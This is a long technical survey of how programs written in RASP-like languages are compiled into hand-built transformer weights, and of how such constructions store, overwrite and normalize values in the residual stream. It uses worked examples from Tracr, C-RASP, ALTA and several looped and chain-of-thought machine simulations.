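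The lists can also be too long, because Lindner and colleagues use simple heuristics that never miss a value but sometimes include values that never occur. Suppose a program computes `indices + 1` and then subtracts `indices`. The result is always 1. But if the compiler pairs every value of the first input (1 to 5) with every value of the second (0 to 4), it gets nine possible results, from −3 to 5. Eight of the nine dimensions in a one-hot slot for the result would then always be zero.

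The programmer marks each variable as categorical (the default), which Tracr stores as a one-hot code, or numerical, which it stores in a single dimension. In `frac_prevs`, both computed variables are numerical because the head has to average `is_x` over several positions. Tracr lets a head copy a categorical variable only if the head never attends to more than one token at a time.

### MLP layers as lookup tables

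The third step turns each node into a piece of a transformer, independently of the others. Tracr merges consecutive element-wise operations into one before turning them into MLP blocks.

If the input is a one-hot variable with k values, the MLP block needs k hidden units, each of which copies one dimension of the input slot, so exactly one unit is 1. Each unit's column in the output matrix holds the code for the function's result for one input value, so multiplying by the output matrix gives the code for the current input's result.

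With two inputs, the block has a hidden unit for every pair of values. The unit for the pair (u, v) computes

$$h_{uv} = \max(0,\; a_u + b_v - 1)$$

where a and b are the two one-hot codes. It is 1 if both values are present and 0 otherwise. To add two numbers modulo 3, for example, the block needs nine units. If both inputs are 2, only the unit for (2, 2) is active, and its output column has a 1 in the dimension for the value 1, because 4 modulo 3 is 1.

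Tracr (Lindner et al.) adds an extra dimension called `one` to the stream to supply the −1 in the formula. The embedding sets `one` to 1 at every position. Tracr's MLP layers have no bias terms, so a unit that needs a constant reads `one` with a suitable weight.

For numerical inputs, Tracr builds a step function. The input can take only known values v₀ < v₁ < v₂ and so on, so the steps can go in the gaps between them. One way to build a step at the threshold t is with two hidden units,

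$$\text{step}_t(x) = \max(0,\; N(x-t)) - \max(0,\; N(x-t) - 1)$$

which is 0 below t, rises to 1 over a distance of 1/N, and then stays at 1. Adding such steps, each multiplied by the change in the function's value, gives the right output at every value that can occur. Between those values the output may be wrong, but the program never needs it there.

### Selectors as matrices

For a selector, Tracr writes the condition as a table with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. For `prevs`, both are positions from 0 to 4, and the table is

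$$B = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

If u_i and u_j are the one-hot codes for two positions, then u_iᵀB u_j is the entry in row i and column j of the table B. The table is therefore the block of W_QK that compares the two slots. Any condition on two variables can be written this way, including conditions other than equality. This is why Tracr's selectors accept only one-hot codes.

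A softmax always has to put its weight somewhere, although a RASP selector may select nothing. Tracr solves this with a mandatory beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), to which a head can attend by default. The complete score is

$$s_{ij} = 100\,\big(u_i^{\top} B\, u_j + \beta \cdot \text{one}_i \cdot \text{bos}_j\big)$$

where bos_j is 1 only at the BOS position and the factor 100 makes the softmax almost exact. Here `one` lets every position give BOS the same score. With β = ½, selected tokens score 100, BOS scores 50 and all other tokens score 0. If the selector picks any token, BOS gets almost no weight, and if it picks none, BOS gets almost all of it. With β = 1, BOS always counts as one more selected token.

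Tracr doesn't allow a programmer to join two selectors with "and" or "or" if they compare different variables. One head could compute "and" by adding the two tables' blocks. Before scaling, a key that meets both conditions would score 2 and all others at most 1, and BOS could be given a score of 3/2. The same sum fails for "or" because keys that meet one condition score 1 and keys that meet both score 2. After the scores are multiplied by 100, the head would ignore the keys that score 1 whenever any key scores 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other matrix reading the same separate slots works either, except for very restricted conditions.

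To get around this, a program can compute a new variable that holds the pair of values and compare that instead. The new variable's slot needs as many dimensions as the two original slots' dimensions multiplied together, so pairing a six-dimensional token code with a five-dimensional position code takes 30 dimensions.

### Layers, slots and the finished weights

In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers. A block must come after every block whose output it reads, and attention and MLP layers must alternate. Finding the smallest model that meets these constraints is a combinatorial optimisation problem, which Tracr solves approximately. It takes the longest path from the input to each node as an upper bound on the node's layer, then uses heuristics to merge blocks that can run in parallel.

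The fifth step builds the stream as the direct sum of all the slots, which means that the slots are laid end to end and the width is the sum of their widths. For `frac_prevs`, the width is 14:

- 5 dimensions for the position, 0 to 4;
- 6 dimensions for the token (the letters a, b, c and x, BOS, and a padding token for short inputs);
- 1 dimension for the constant `one`;
- 1 dimension for `is_x`;
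- 1 dimension for `frac_prevs`.

The embedding fills the first twelve, and the other two start at zero.

Up to this point, Tracr represents the model in an intermediate language called Craft, in which dimensions have labels such as `tokens:a` instead of numbers. In the sixth step, it merges parallel blocks into single layers and splits each W_QK and W_OV into the four matrices that a head needs. For the `frac_prevs` head, a possible split is

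$$k_j = \begin{bmatrix} u_j \\ \text{bos}_j \end{bmatrix}, \qquad q_i = 100 \begin{bmatrix} B^{\top} u_i \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{one}_i \end{bmatrix}$$

with six dimensions each. The value is a single number, the content of `is_x`, and the output matrix writes it to `frac_prevs`. To support a different transformer implementation, a developer would only have to rewrite this last step.

### Running frac_prevs

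The compiled model has four layers because the architecture starts with attention and pairs each attention layer with an MLP layer, but only two of the four do anything. The table below shows the final contents of each slot for the input "xacx". The first two rows give the value whose dimension is set to 1.

| Slot | Written by | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | embedding | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
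| token | embedding | BOS | x | a | c | x |
| `one` | embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `is_x` | MLP 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | attention 2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

1. Attention layer 1 has all-zero output and leaves the stream as it was.
2. MLP layer 1 looks up the token and writes 1 to `is_x` wherever it is "x".
3. Attention layer 2 averages `is_x` over the selected positions. At the "a", the scores are 50 for BOS, 100 for the first x, 100 for the "a" itself and 0 for the two later tokens. The two selected tokens get a weight of ½ each, BOS gets about 10⁻²², and the average is ½.
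4. MLP layer 2 again adds nothing, and the output matrix reads `frac_prevs`.

A person writing these weights by hand would probably drop `is_x`. The dimension for the token "x" already holds the same 0 or 1, so the head could read it directly, which would remove the need for an extra dimension and an MLP layer. Tracr gives each operation in the program its own slot, even if the stream already holds the same information.

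Related computations can share layers. Another of Lindner and colleagues' programs subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets, so it uses `frac_prevs` twice. The compiled model still has four layers. MLP layer 1 computes both indicators, attention layer 2 has two heads, and MLP layer 2, which was unused before, does the subtraction.

### Sorting

The program `sort_unique` sorts a sequence of distinct numbers. Slightly condensed and with other variable names, it reads:

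```
lower  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank   = selector_width(lower)
result = aggregate(select(rank, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The function `selector_width` counts how many tokens each row of a selector selects. If w tokens are smaller than the current one, the current one belongs in position w, counting from 0. (Lindner and colleagues print `<=` in the first line, which would also count the token itself and shift every position by one, but they describe the selector as picking smaller tokens.)

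An attention head produces averages, so it can't output w directly. Tracr sets β to 1, so that BOS always counts as selected, and has the head copy a number that is 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere. The head therefore outputs the attention weight on BOS, 1/(1 + w). The next MLP layer converts this back to w and writes it to `rank` as a one-hot code. On the input "312", the head outputs ⅓, 1 and ½, and the MLP turns these into the target positions 2, 0 and 1. In the second attention layer, each position attends to the token whose target position equals its own index and copies it, which produces "123".

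Repeated numbers break the program. On "112", both 1s get the target position 0, so position 0 selects two tokens and position 1 selects none. Weiss and colleagues' original sorting program breaks ties with a composite selector, which Tracr doesn't accept. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of its index to each number before sorting, so that no two are equal.

### The limits of Tracr's design

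Lindner and colleagues list several ways in which their compiled models differ from trained ones. The slots line up with the coordinates, so a compiled model can be read by looking at single entries of the stream. Rotating the stream would hide this alignment. They warn that an interpretability tool could do well on compiled models by exploiting the alignment, and they regard tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for these tools.

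Tracr also reserves each variable's slot in every layer. Only one head needs `is_x`, but its dimension exists from the embedding to the output. Lindner and colleagues expect real models to use a more compressed representation and reuse dimensions, and they experiment with compressing compiled models into narrower streams. Tracr's layer assignment is correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary, and the compiled models have no layer normalization.

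Some limits come from RASP. Its selectors either select a token or don't, so they can't spread weight unevenly among the selected tokens as a trained attention head can. A RASP program also returns a definite output at each position, whereas a language model returns probabilities for the next token, often with many components each raising or lowering the probability of some tokens.

Other compilers make different choices about what to store. They avoid some of these limits, usually by giving up something else.

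### Variables that describe tokens: QKVL

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compiles production systems, an old type of program from symbolic AI made of rules that each have a condition and an action. The programs are written in a language called PSL. One compiler translates PSL into QKVL, a lower-level language for an abstract machine that works with queries, keys and values made of symbols, and another translates QKVL into weights.

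Each variable has its own subspace of the residual stream, as in Tracr, and a vector in that subspace represents its value. Each layer carries out one production, a rule that pairs a condition with an action. The match between query and key tests the condition, and the value vector performs the action by setting variables to new values.

A Tracr slot holds the result of one operation in the program, whereas Smolensky and colleagues' variables describe a token's place in the text. Their task is to fill in a template from a single example. Given that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network has to turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". A variable at each of the positions of "my", "big" and "dog" records that the three words belong to the same part of the sentence, and later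 queries search for this information.

The network has no MLP layers because the task only requires moving tokens, not changing them. A query can also name several variables at once, so a single head can test the kind of "and" condition that Tracr excludes. If several positions match, the network takes the leftmost or the rightmost one instead of averaging them. With the rightmost rule, the lookup of `k` described earlier would return the later of two assignments, as Python does.

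These properties depend on discrete attention, in which one position gets all the attention weight, so the network's weights wouldn't work unchanged in a standard transformer with softmax. Smolensky and colleagues prove that PSL can express any computable function, but they say their work is about what such networks can compute and doesn't show that training would find these programs.

### Pairs of opposite numbers: C-RASP

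In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) object that Tracr limits the input length and compiles some operations only approximately. They define a smaller language, C-RASP, and prove that every C-RASP program has an exact equivalent in a standard softmax transformer with layer normalization, for inputs of any length. The proof shows how to construct the transformer, but the paper doesn't come with a working compiler.

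A C-RASP program has two types of variable: Booleans, which are true or false at each position, and counts, such as the number of opening brackets so far. Each variable occupies two dimensions, which hold a number and its negative. A true Boolean is stored as (−1, 1) and a false one as (1, −1). A count C at position i is stored as (−C/(i+1), C/(i+1)), because attention averages over BOS and the i tokens up to that position.

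Yang and colleagues' manual uses the same pairs so that layer normalization only rescales each position by its own factor. This rescaling still interferes with counting, which requires Booleans to have the same size at every position. Yang and Chiang normalize the stream itself after each layer and use this to restore the sizes.

Take the third position of the string `())`, where the program should test whether the number of closing brackets (2) is at most the number of opening brackets (1). The counts are stored as 2/4 and 1/4. The MLP layer computes

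$$\frac{C_{\text{open}} - C_{\text{close}} + \tfrac12}{i+1} = \frac{1 - 2 + \tfrac12}{4} = -\frac18$$

and limits the result to the range from −⅛ to ⅛. Since counts are whole numbers, the result is always one of the two ends, here the negative one, which means false. The same layer also limits every other entry in the stream to ±⅛. All entries now have the same absolute value, so dividing by the standard deviation turns each of them into 1 or −1. The stream also has a pair that holds 1/(i+1). Normalization rescales it together with the counts, so the comparison comes out the same at any scale.

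This step preserves the Booleans and destroys the counts. The counts are no longer needed because Yang and Chiang arrange each program so that every count is compared in the same block that computes it. Boolean slots therefore keep their values for the whole computation, while count slots keep theirs only briefly.

C-RASP has no selectors, which lets it avoid a length limit. The query and key matrices of its heads are all zeros, so each head gives equal weight to every position up to the current one. The stream therefore needs no position codes, which would grow with the length of the input if they were one-hot. Without selectors, though, a program can't look anything up. Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP can't even recognise strings that contain "aa", though the two-line RASP program for repeated tokens can.

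### Slots that change their value: ALTA

In all the programs above that Tracr compiles, each variable gets its value once. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a language and compiler for programs with loops. All layers of the compiled network share weights, so each layer is one pass through the loop, and the network can stop when a chosen variable shows that the work is done. Because of the shared weights, each variable has to stay in the same slot, where its value is updated.

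ALTA has categorical variables, which use one-hot codes, and numerical variables, which use one dimension each. It also has set variables, which use one dimension for each possible member, with a 1 for every member in the set. If a query holds the set {0, 1, 2}, its dot product with a key is 1 when the key holds the value 1 and 0 when the key holds 4. ALTA tests only for equality and membership, but sets can express the conditions it lacks. For example, if each position holds the set of all indices up to its own, a head that uses this set as a query selects the same tokens as `prevs`.

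Their main example finds the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Each position has a bit called `parity`, which starts as the input bit, and a bit called `done`, which starts as 1 only at the first position. In every layer, two heads copy both bits from the position to the left into the slots `parity_left` and `done_left`. If the left neighbour is done and the current position is not, the MLP layer combines the two parity bits and sets `done` to 1. On the input 1, 0, 1 this gives:

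| | `parity` | `done` |
|---|---|---|
| after the embedding | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| after layer 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| after layer 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last position holds 0, because the string has two 1s. With a position code and a code for the left neighbour's position, the stream has 14 dimensions for three tokens. Adding layers would not widen it, whereas Tracr would need new slots for every pass of an unrolled loop.

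The MLP layer consists of transition rules. In layer 2, the third position meets the conditions of the rule "if `done` is 0, `done_left` is 1, `parity_left` is 1 and `parity` is 1, then `parity` becomes 0". The rule has one hidden unit, which adds up the four dimensions in question and subtracts 3, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is 1 only if all four conditions hold. Its output column has −1 in the dimension for "`parity` = 1" and +1 in the dimension for "`parity` = 0", so the slot changes as follows:

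$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The slots that the heads write to also need clearing. The same head writes to `parity_left` again in the next layer, and if the old code were still there, the sum could be (1, 1), which doesn't encode any value. Four of the program's seven rules therefore do nothing but reset `parity_left` and `done_left` to zeros at the end of each layer.

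Rules also make the MLP layers much smaller. A full lookup table for five-letter words over an alphabet of 26 would need 26⁵ hidden units, almost 12 million, but a program that recognises 1,000 particular words needs only 1,000 rules. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a benchmark that asks for translations of commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP layers have fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The model gets every example right, though the longest ones can take up to 512 layers.

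ALTA shares some of Tracr's limits. It omits layer normalization and has little support for numerical work. It also has no default for failed lookups. If a head copies a categorical variable and selects no token, or more than one, the result is undefined. ALTA's interpreter, which runs programs symbolically, stops with an error if a later step reads that result.

Shaw and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds programs like theirs. They trained several types of transformer on parity for strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. A version of the step-by-step program with relative positions works for any length, given enough layers. The trained models instead behaved like a program that counts the 1s in a single layer and stores whether each count is odd. They handled some longer strings but failed when a string contained more 1s than any in training.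 The step-by-step program has 7 rules against the other's 31 but needs many more layers. In this experiment, training seems to have favoured shallow solutions over short programs. On SCAN, trained models with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers also generalised poorly.

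## Hand-built transformers that overwrite and reuse their storage

A transformer that executes a program by repeating the same layers for each instruction has to overwrite old values, as a processor does with its registers. Its weights are fixed, so every repetition reads from and writes to the same slots. Layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so writing 7 to a register slot that holds 5 leaves 12 unless the 5 is also removed. Write-once constructions give every result a new slot, which would take a thousand slots for a thousand steps, and layers with fixed weights couldn't move to a new slot each time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study transformers that repeat a block of layers in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, and they call the necessary bookkeeping "memory management".

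### Subtracting the old value

ALTA's rules clear a one-hot slot by subtracting a code that the rule already contains. A slot that could hold any number needs a more general method, and Yang and colleagues give one. As in the layer for the larger of two numbers, two hidden units split a number x into max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose difference is x. Output weights of −1 and +1 turn them into −x. Adding such units to an MLP layer f gives a new layer f′ with

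$$W_1' = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ I \\ -I \end{bmatrix}, \quad b_1' = \begin{bmatrix} b_1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_2' = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & -I & I \end{bmatrix}, \quad b_2' = b_2$$

The new layer outputs f(x) − x, so the stream becomes x + f(x) − x = f(x), as if the architecture replaced the old vector instead of adding to it.

Cancelling the whole stream takes 2d extra hidden units, but by the routing lemma, a builder can cancel a single slot of b dimensions the same way with 2b units. In the register example, the two units hold 5 and 0, the layer outputs 7 − 5 = 2, and adding this to the stream changes the slot from 5 to 7.

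### Long memory in the sequence, working memory in the stream

The residual stream has a fixed width, but the token sequence can grow, so constructions that execute instructions store the program's long-term memory across the sequence. The stream at the current position holds only the current instruction, its operands and its result. Attention heads fetch the operands, and MLP layers compute the result.

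*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou et al., 2023) puts the program and its data at separate positions in the input sequence, with a few more positions for a scratchpad, which includes a pointer to the current instruction. Each pass through a fixed stack of layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the input to the next pass. A single type of instruction, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps if the result is not positive, is enough for a universal computer. The streams at the data positions carry over between passes, so every store instruction changes a stream that already has content, and the network must subtract the old value.

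A model that generates text can avoid this by keeping its memory in the text. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) simulate a word-RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any w-bit memory cell in one step. The model writes its chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer, as a log of memory writes. To set cell a to v, the model appends a block containing a "memory write" marker, a separator, the w bits of a, another separator and the w bits of v. To read cell a, it looks for the most recent block with that address. Older blocks for the same cell stay in the text, but lookups no longer return them.

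Registers live in the same memory under reserved addresses, and the program counter (the number of the current instruction) is cell 0. The network goes through four groups of layers:

1. It looks up cell 0 to get the program counter.
2. It loads the instruction's operands. An MLP layer compares the program counter with every line number of the program, which the weights contain. For each line, a separate group of heads reads the registers that this line uses, all lines at once, and the MLP copies only the active line's results into shared operand slots. If an operand is itself an address, as in "the cell whose number is in register 1", a further lookup fetches its content.
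3. One MLP layer computes the result and the next program counter.
4. The last group outputs the new memory blocks, one token at a time.

For the fourth group, the stream has an address slot and a value slot for each write, each w dimensions wide and in binary. An instruction that changes one register and the program counter makes two writes. With 16-bit words, these take 64 dimensions of the stream and 71 tokens of text, including the marker that ends the step.

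The network runs the same layers at every token, including while it is still writing out a step. At those tokens, a lookup may hit the current step's half-finished block and return the wrong operand. Li and colleagues therefore use only what the first three groups compute at the end-of-step marker, where every block in the log is complete. At each later token of the step, a head copies the address and value slots from the latest marker, and the network uses the distance to that marker to select the next output bit.

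This network doesn't need to clear slots because each new token starts with a fresh stream. It doesn't need to overwrite earlier blocks either, because the latest block counts. Multiplication and division need about w rounds of intermediate results, which the network also stores in the log. It writes each partial result to a private memory cell and reads it back in the next round. An instruction then takes on the order of w² tokens instead of w.

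The total width is on the order of w² as well, because the network uses w heads, each about w wide, to collect the bits of a word from w tokens. The word size w must grow with the logarithm of the input length and running time, so longer computations require a wider network with new weights. Li and colleagues also describe two fixed-width versions, which store each number in four dimensions instead of w. One adds a recurrent layer, and in the other each step of the chain of thought is a vector instead of a token.

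### A stream of plus and minus ones

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) simulates the same type of machine with a narrower stream by reusing slots within a single position. The construction depends on attention heads that round each entry of their queries and keys to +1 or −1. Each head then returns the value from the latest earlier position whose key equals the query in every entry, or zeros if no key matches.

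The log resembles that of Li and colleagues, but it distinguishes registers from memory cells and records the program counter separately. In the paper's example, words have 3 bits, and a five-instruction program reads a number from cell 1, doubles it and stores it back. The input is 2, and cell 0 holds the input's length, 1. Each instruction adds a `step` marker, its write and the new program counter to the log. The table shows the three bits of each word together, although each bit is a separate token.

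| Instruction | Address and value written | Program counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (the input) | `mem` 000 : 001 and `mem` 001 : 010 | 000 |
| Set R₁ to 1 | `reg` 001 : 001 | 001 |
| Load cell R₁ into R₀ | `reg` 000 : 010 | 010 |
| Add R₀ to itself | `reg` 000 : 100 | 011 |
| Store R₀ in cell R₁ | `mem` 001 : 100 | 100 |

Afterwards the machine halts and the network outputs the contents of cells 0 and 1.

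Every entry of the stream is +1 or −1 before and after every attention or MLP layer. Brösamle divides the entries into named fields. A flag has one entry, with +1 for true, and a word has w entries, with +1 for a 1 bit and −1 for a 0 bit. An empty field is all −1, so an empty word reads as the number 0. The fields add up to d = 9w + 62 dimensions:

| Fields | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| A constant +1, the current token, its role and its distance from the last marker | w + 23 |
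| The last w tokens, as a word | w |
| Address and type of a finished log entry | w + 1 |
| Operands A and B | 2w |
| Workspace words X, Y, Z and Q | 4w |
| Decoded instruction | 19 |
| Carry and comparison flags, summary of the finished step | 9 |
| Next token | 10 |

The stream has 89 dimensions for 3-bit words and 638 for 64-bit words. The network collects the w bits of a word one layer at a time, using a single head per layer that copies from the previous position. This avoids the w parallel heads of the other simulation but makes the network 2w + 6 layers deep.

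MLP layers change the fields through neurons that each test for one pattern. Suppose a pattern fixes the signs of k entries. A neuron gives each of these entries a weight of +1 or −1, according to the sign that the pattern requires, and has a bias of 1 − k:

$$h = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{c} s_c\, x_c + 1 - k\Big), \qquad s_c = \pm 1$$

If all k entries match, the sum is k and h is 1. Each mismatch lowers the sum by 2, so a single mismatch brings the total, including the bias, to −1 and h to 0. The output weights are +2, −2 or 0. Brösamle arranges the patterns so that a neuron adds 2 only to entries that are −1, turning them into +1, and subtracts 2 only from entries that are +1, turning them into −1. Two neurons never change the same entry at once, so the stream still contains only +1 and −1 after the layer.

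Addition shows how this works. The network handles one bit per layer, starting with the lowest, and keeps the carry in a flag. For each combination of the two operand bits and the carry there is one neuron, which also checks that the instruction is an addition. The neuron for the bits 1 and 1 with no carry computes

$$h = \max(0,\; \text{add} + A_s + B_s - \text{carry} - 3)$$

and adds 2 to the carry flag. The result bit should be 0, which it already is. In the example above, the network adds 2 and 2, so both operands are 010:

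| Bit | Operand bits | Carry before | Changes to the stream | X afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0, 0 | 0 | none | 000 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0 | +2 to the carry | 000 |
| Highest | 0, 0 | 1 | +2 to the highest bit of X, −2 to the carry | 100 |

The word X ends up holding 4, and the carry flag is back at its empty value.

Clearing a word takes one neuron per bit, which subtracts 2 if the bit is +1. Replacing a word with a copy of another takes two neurons per bit, one for each direction of change. Attention heads write only to empty fields, where every bit is −1. A head copies x + 1, which is 0 or 2, and adding this to the −1 already there gives x. If a lookup finds no match, the head returns zeros and the field stays empty, which is correct because a cell that the program never wrote to contains 0.

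The workspace words serve several purposes in turn. The next table follows the step that loads cell R₁ into R₀, at its `step` token, with w = 3:

| After | X | Y | Z | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4: decode the instruction | 001 (register to read) | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| Layer 5: read the register, then clear X | 000 | 000 | 000 | 001 (its content) |
| Layer 6: load the cell with that address | 010 (loaded value) | 000 | 000 | 001 |
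| Layer 11: prepare the output | 010 (value to write) | 000 (register R₀) | 010 (next instruction) | 001 |

In a multiplication, X and Y together hold the running upper part of the product while Q collects the product's finished lower bits, one per layer. The network then copies Q into X and clears Y. Without this reuse, the register number, the loaded value and the result would each need their own w dimensions. No later layer changes the operands or the word read from the recent tokens.

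These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them. They also rely on attention that picks a single position. Brösamle trained language models of up to 834 million parameters with one such mechanism, latest-exact-match attention. At the larger sizes, these models roughly matched softmax transformers that had slightly more than half as many parameters.

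### One scale for every slot

The simulation with +1 and −1 has no layer normalization, and neither does the cancelling construction. Practical transformers normalize the stream before each read, an arrangement known as pre-norm, and the division couples all the slots, as described earlier. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, analyse the consequences. For simplicity they take the version that divides by the vector's length. If the stream x is the sum of the contents x_α of several slots at right angles, and a matrix P_α picks out one of them, then the read gives

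$$P_\alpha\, \frac{x}{|x|} = \frac{x_\alpha}{\sqrt{\sum_\beta |x_\beta|^2}}$$

The numerator depends only on the chosen slot, but the denominator, the length of the whole stream, depends on every slot.

Dividing the layer's input by the length of the residual stream vector is enough to break the cancelling construction. If a slot holds 5 and the vector has length 10, the two extra hidden units compute 0.5 instead of 5, so the layer subtracts 0.5 and leaves 4.5 in the slot. Fixed weights can't correct for this, because the length may be 20 at the next position.

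Menary and colleagues prove that heads can read slots independently under pre-norm only if the slots are at right angles and the content of each slot always has the same length, which means it lies on a sphere. Without normalization, the slots need only be linearly independent, and lengths can vary. Fixing the length removes one degree of freedom per slot, so a three-dimensional slot can represent only points on a two-dimensional surface, and a one-dimensional slot can represent only two values, +c and −c.

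One-hot codes meet the condition if every slot is full at every position when a layer reads, because each code has length 1. Brösamle's stream also meets it, because every entry is ±1. Its length is therefore always √d, and dividing by the root mean square of the entries would change nothing. A slot that holds an ordinary number fails the condition, as does a slot that is full at some positions and empty at others.

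The danger is mostly in attention. Suppose a head compares two earlier positions, whose keys would score 10 and 9.5 without normalization. If the denominator is 10 per cent larger at the first position, its score falls to about 9.1 and the head attends to the other one. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. They trained models to add numbers and then changed the lengths of the vectors by up to 10 per cent, which caused collapse about 1 per cent of the time. The experiment measures how sensitive the trained models are to interference of that size, but it doesn't establish that slots in those models interfere without this intervention. Menary and colleagues expect a fully trained model to handle the problem on familiar inputs.

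They also tested an alternative that normalizes the queries, keys and values after the head's matrices have selected a slot, which in theory removes the interference because the other slots no longer affect the scale. On the addition task, this version did about as well as pre-norm on inputs like those in training and worse on other inputs.

### Storing a number with its negative

Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean before dividing, so it can shift the values in a ±1 stream, whose mean depends on how many entries are +1. The pairs of opposite numbers described earlier keep the mean at 0. For true-or-false values coded as in C-RASP, Yang and colleagues note that the variance is also fixed. It equals 1, so a stream made only of such pairs passes through layer normalization unchanged. Using pairs doubles the width, so the 638 dimensions for 64-bit words would become 1,276.

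With pairs of arbitrary numbers, the mean is fixed but the variance is not, and the layer still receives each number divided by an unknown factor. To make the factor harmless, a builder can store a known constant next to the number. Merrill and Sabharwal write a number z as

$$\psi(z) = (z,\; 1,\; -z,\; -1)$$

Dividing the vector by any positive number keeps the ratio of its first two entries at z, so a later layer can still use z. For z = 3, the vector (3, 1, −3, −1) has length √20, and dividing by that length gives (0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224), whose first two entries still have a ratio of 3. The normalized vector, which they call φ(z), lies at a different point on a circle for each z, and its length is always 1, so it satisfies the condition of Menary and colleagues for any z.

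Layers can compute with φ(z) without recovering z first. Li and colleagues show that a layer can multiply z by a and add b by replacing the first entry s₁ with as₁ + bs₂, where s₂ is the second entry, changing the third entry to match, and normalizing again. Adding 1 to the 3 above makes the first entry 0.894, and dividing that by the second entry, 0.224, gives 4.

### Writing and then resetting

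To clear a stored number, a layer needs its exact value, but normalization gives the layer only a rescaled copy. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly modified architecture, masked pre-norm, in which each layer multiplies the stream by a mask that keeps only selected dimensions and then normalizes the result. The scale then depends only on the slots that the layer reads. They acknowledge that this differs from practice. Li and colleagues point out that some newer designs, which normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, nearly achieve the same effect without an additional mask.

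A layer can clear a slot that holds φ(z) by reading φ(z) and writing −φ(z). This works because φ(z) has length 1, so normalizing the slot alone doesn't change it. The same method fails if the slot holds ψ(z), because normalization changes the vector. For z = 3, the slot holds (3, 1, …) but the layer receives (0.671, 0.224, …), and subtracting that leaves (2.329, 0.776, …).

Merrill and Sabharwal instead compute the value a second time. A layer reads some inputs and writes its output to an empty slot. As long as the inputs are still in the stream, a second layer can repeat the calculation with all signs reversed and write the result to the same slot. The two outputs cancel exactly, whatever their lengths.

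Testing whether two numbers x and y are equal takes both a write and a reset:

1. An attention layer computes x − y and writes it to a temporary slot.
2. The MLP layer reads the temporary slot alone, so normalization reduces the content to its sign σ, which is 1, −1 or 0. It writes 1 − max(0, σ) − max(0, −σ) to the output slot, which is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise.
3. The next layer computes y − x and adds it to the temporary slot, which returns to 0.

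The reset means that the same layers can run this test again in the next round of a loop.

Their main construction depends on such resets. It recognises regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, such as strings with an even number of 1s. The network combines the tokens in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. A string of n tokens takes about log₂ n rounds of the same eight layers, followed by nine final layers. For 1,000 tokens, that is ten rounds and 89 layers in total.

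In each round, an active position replaces its stored result with a combination of that result and the one from its left neighbour. Take the parity of a string, with (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd, and suppose that both neighbours hold "odd":

| | Own result | Neighbour's result | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| A head copies the neighbour's result | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
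| An MLP layer looks up the combination | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (½, 0) |
| The next layer overwrites and clears | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The lookup may produce a vector of the wrong length, here ½ instead of 1, but its direction gives the right answer and normalization restores the length. In the last step, a single layer adds "new minus old" to the first slot, subtracts the copied result from the second, and repeats the lookup with reversed signs to clear the third. It can do all three at once because it reads everything it needs from the stream before writing to it.

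### How errors build up

Most of these constructions assume exact attention and arithmetic. With a softmax, a little weight always goes to the wrong positions. In the earlier lookup of `k`, the matching position received a weight of about 0.9997, so a stored 1 is read as about 0.9997 if the other positions hold zeros.

If a looped network passes the value through one such lookup in every round, the value shrinks to 0.9997ᵀ after T rounds, which is about 0.74 after 1,000. Clearing a slot can also add error. Subtracting exactly 1 from a slot containing 0.9997 leaves −0.0003, and if this happens in every round, the remainder reaches −0.3 after 1,000 rounds. The cancelling construction avoids this because it subtracts what the slot actually holds.

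The general behaviour depends on what the network does with the value between rounds. Suppose that the stored number is off by e_t, that each round multiplies it by a, and that every round adds a fresh error of at most δ. In the worst case,

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta, \qquad e_T = \delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{T-1})$$

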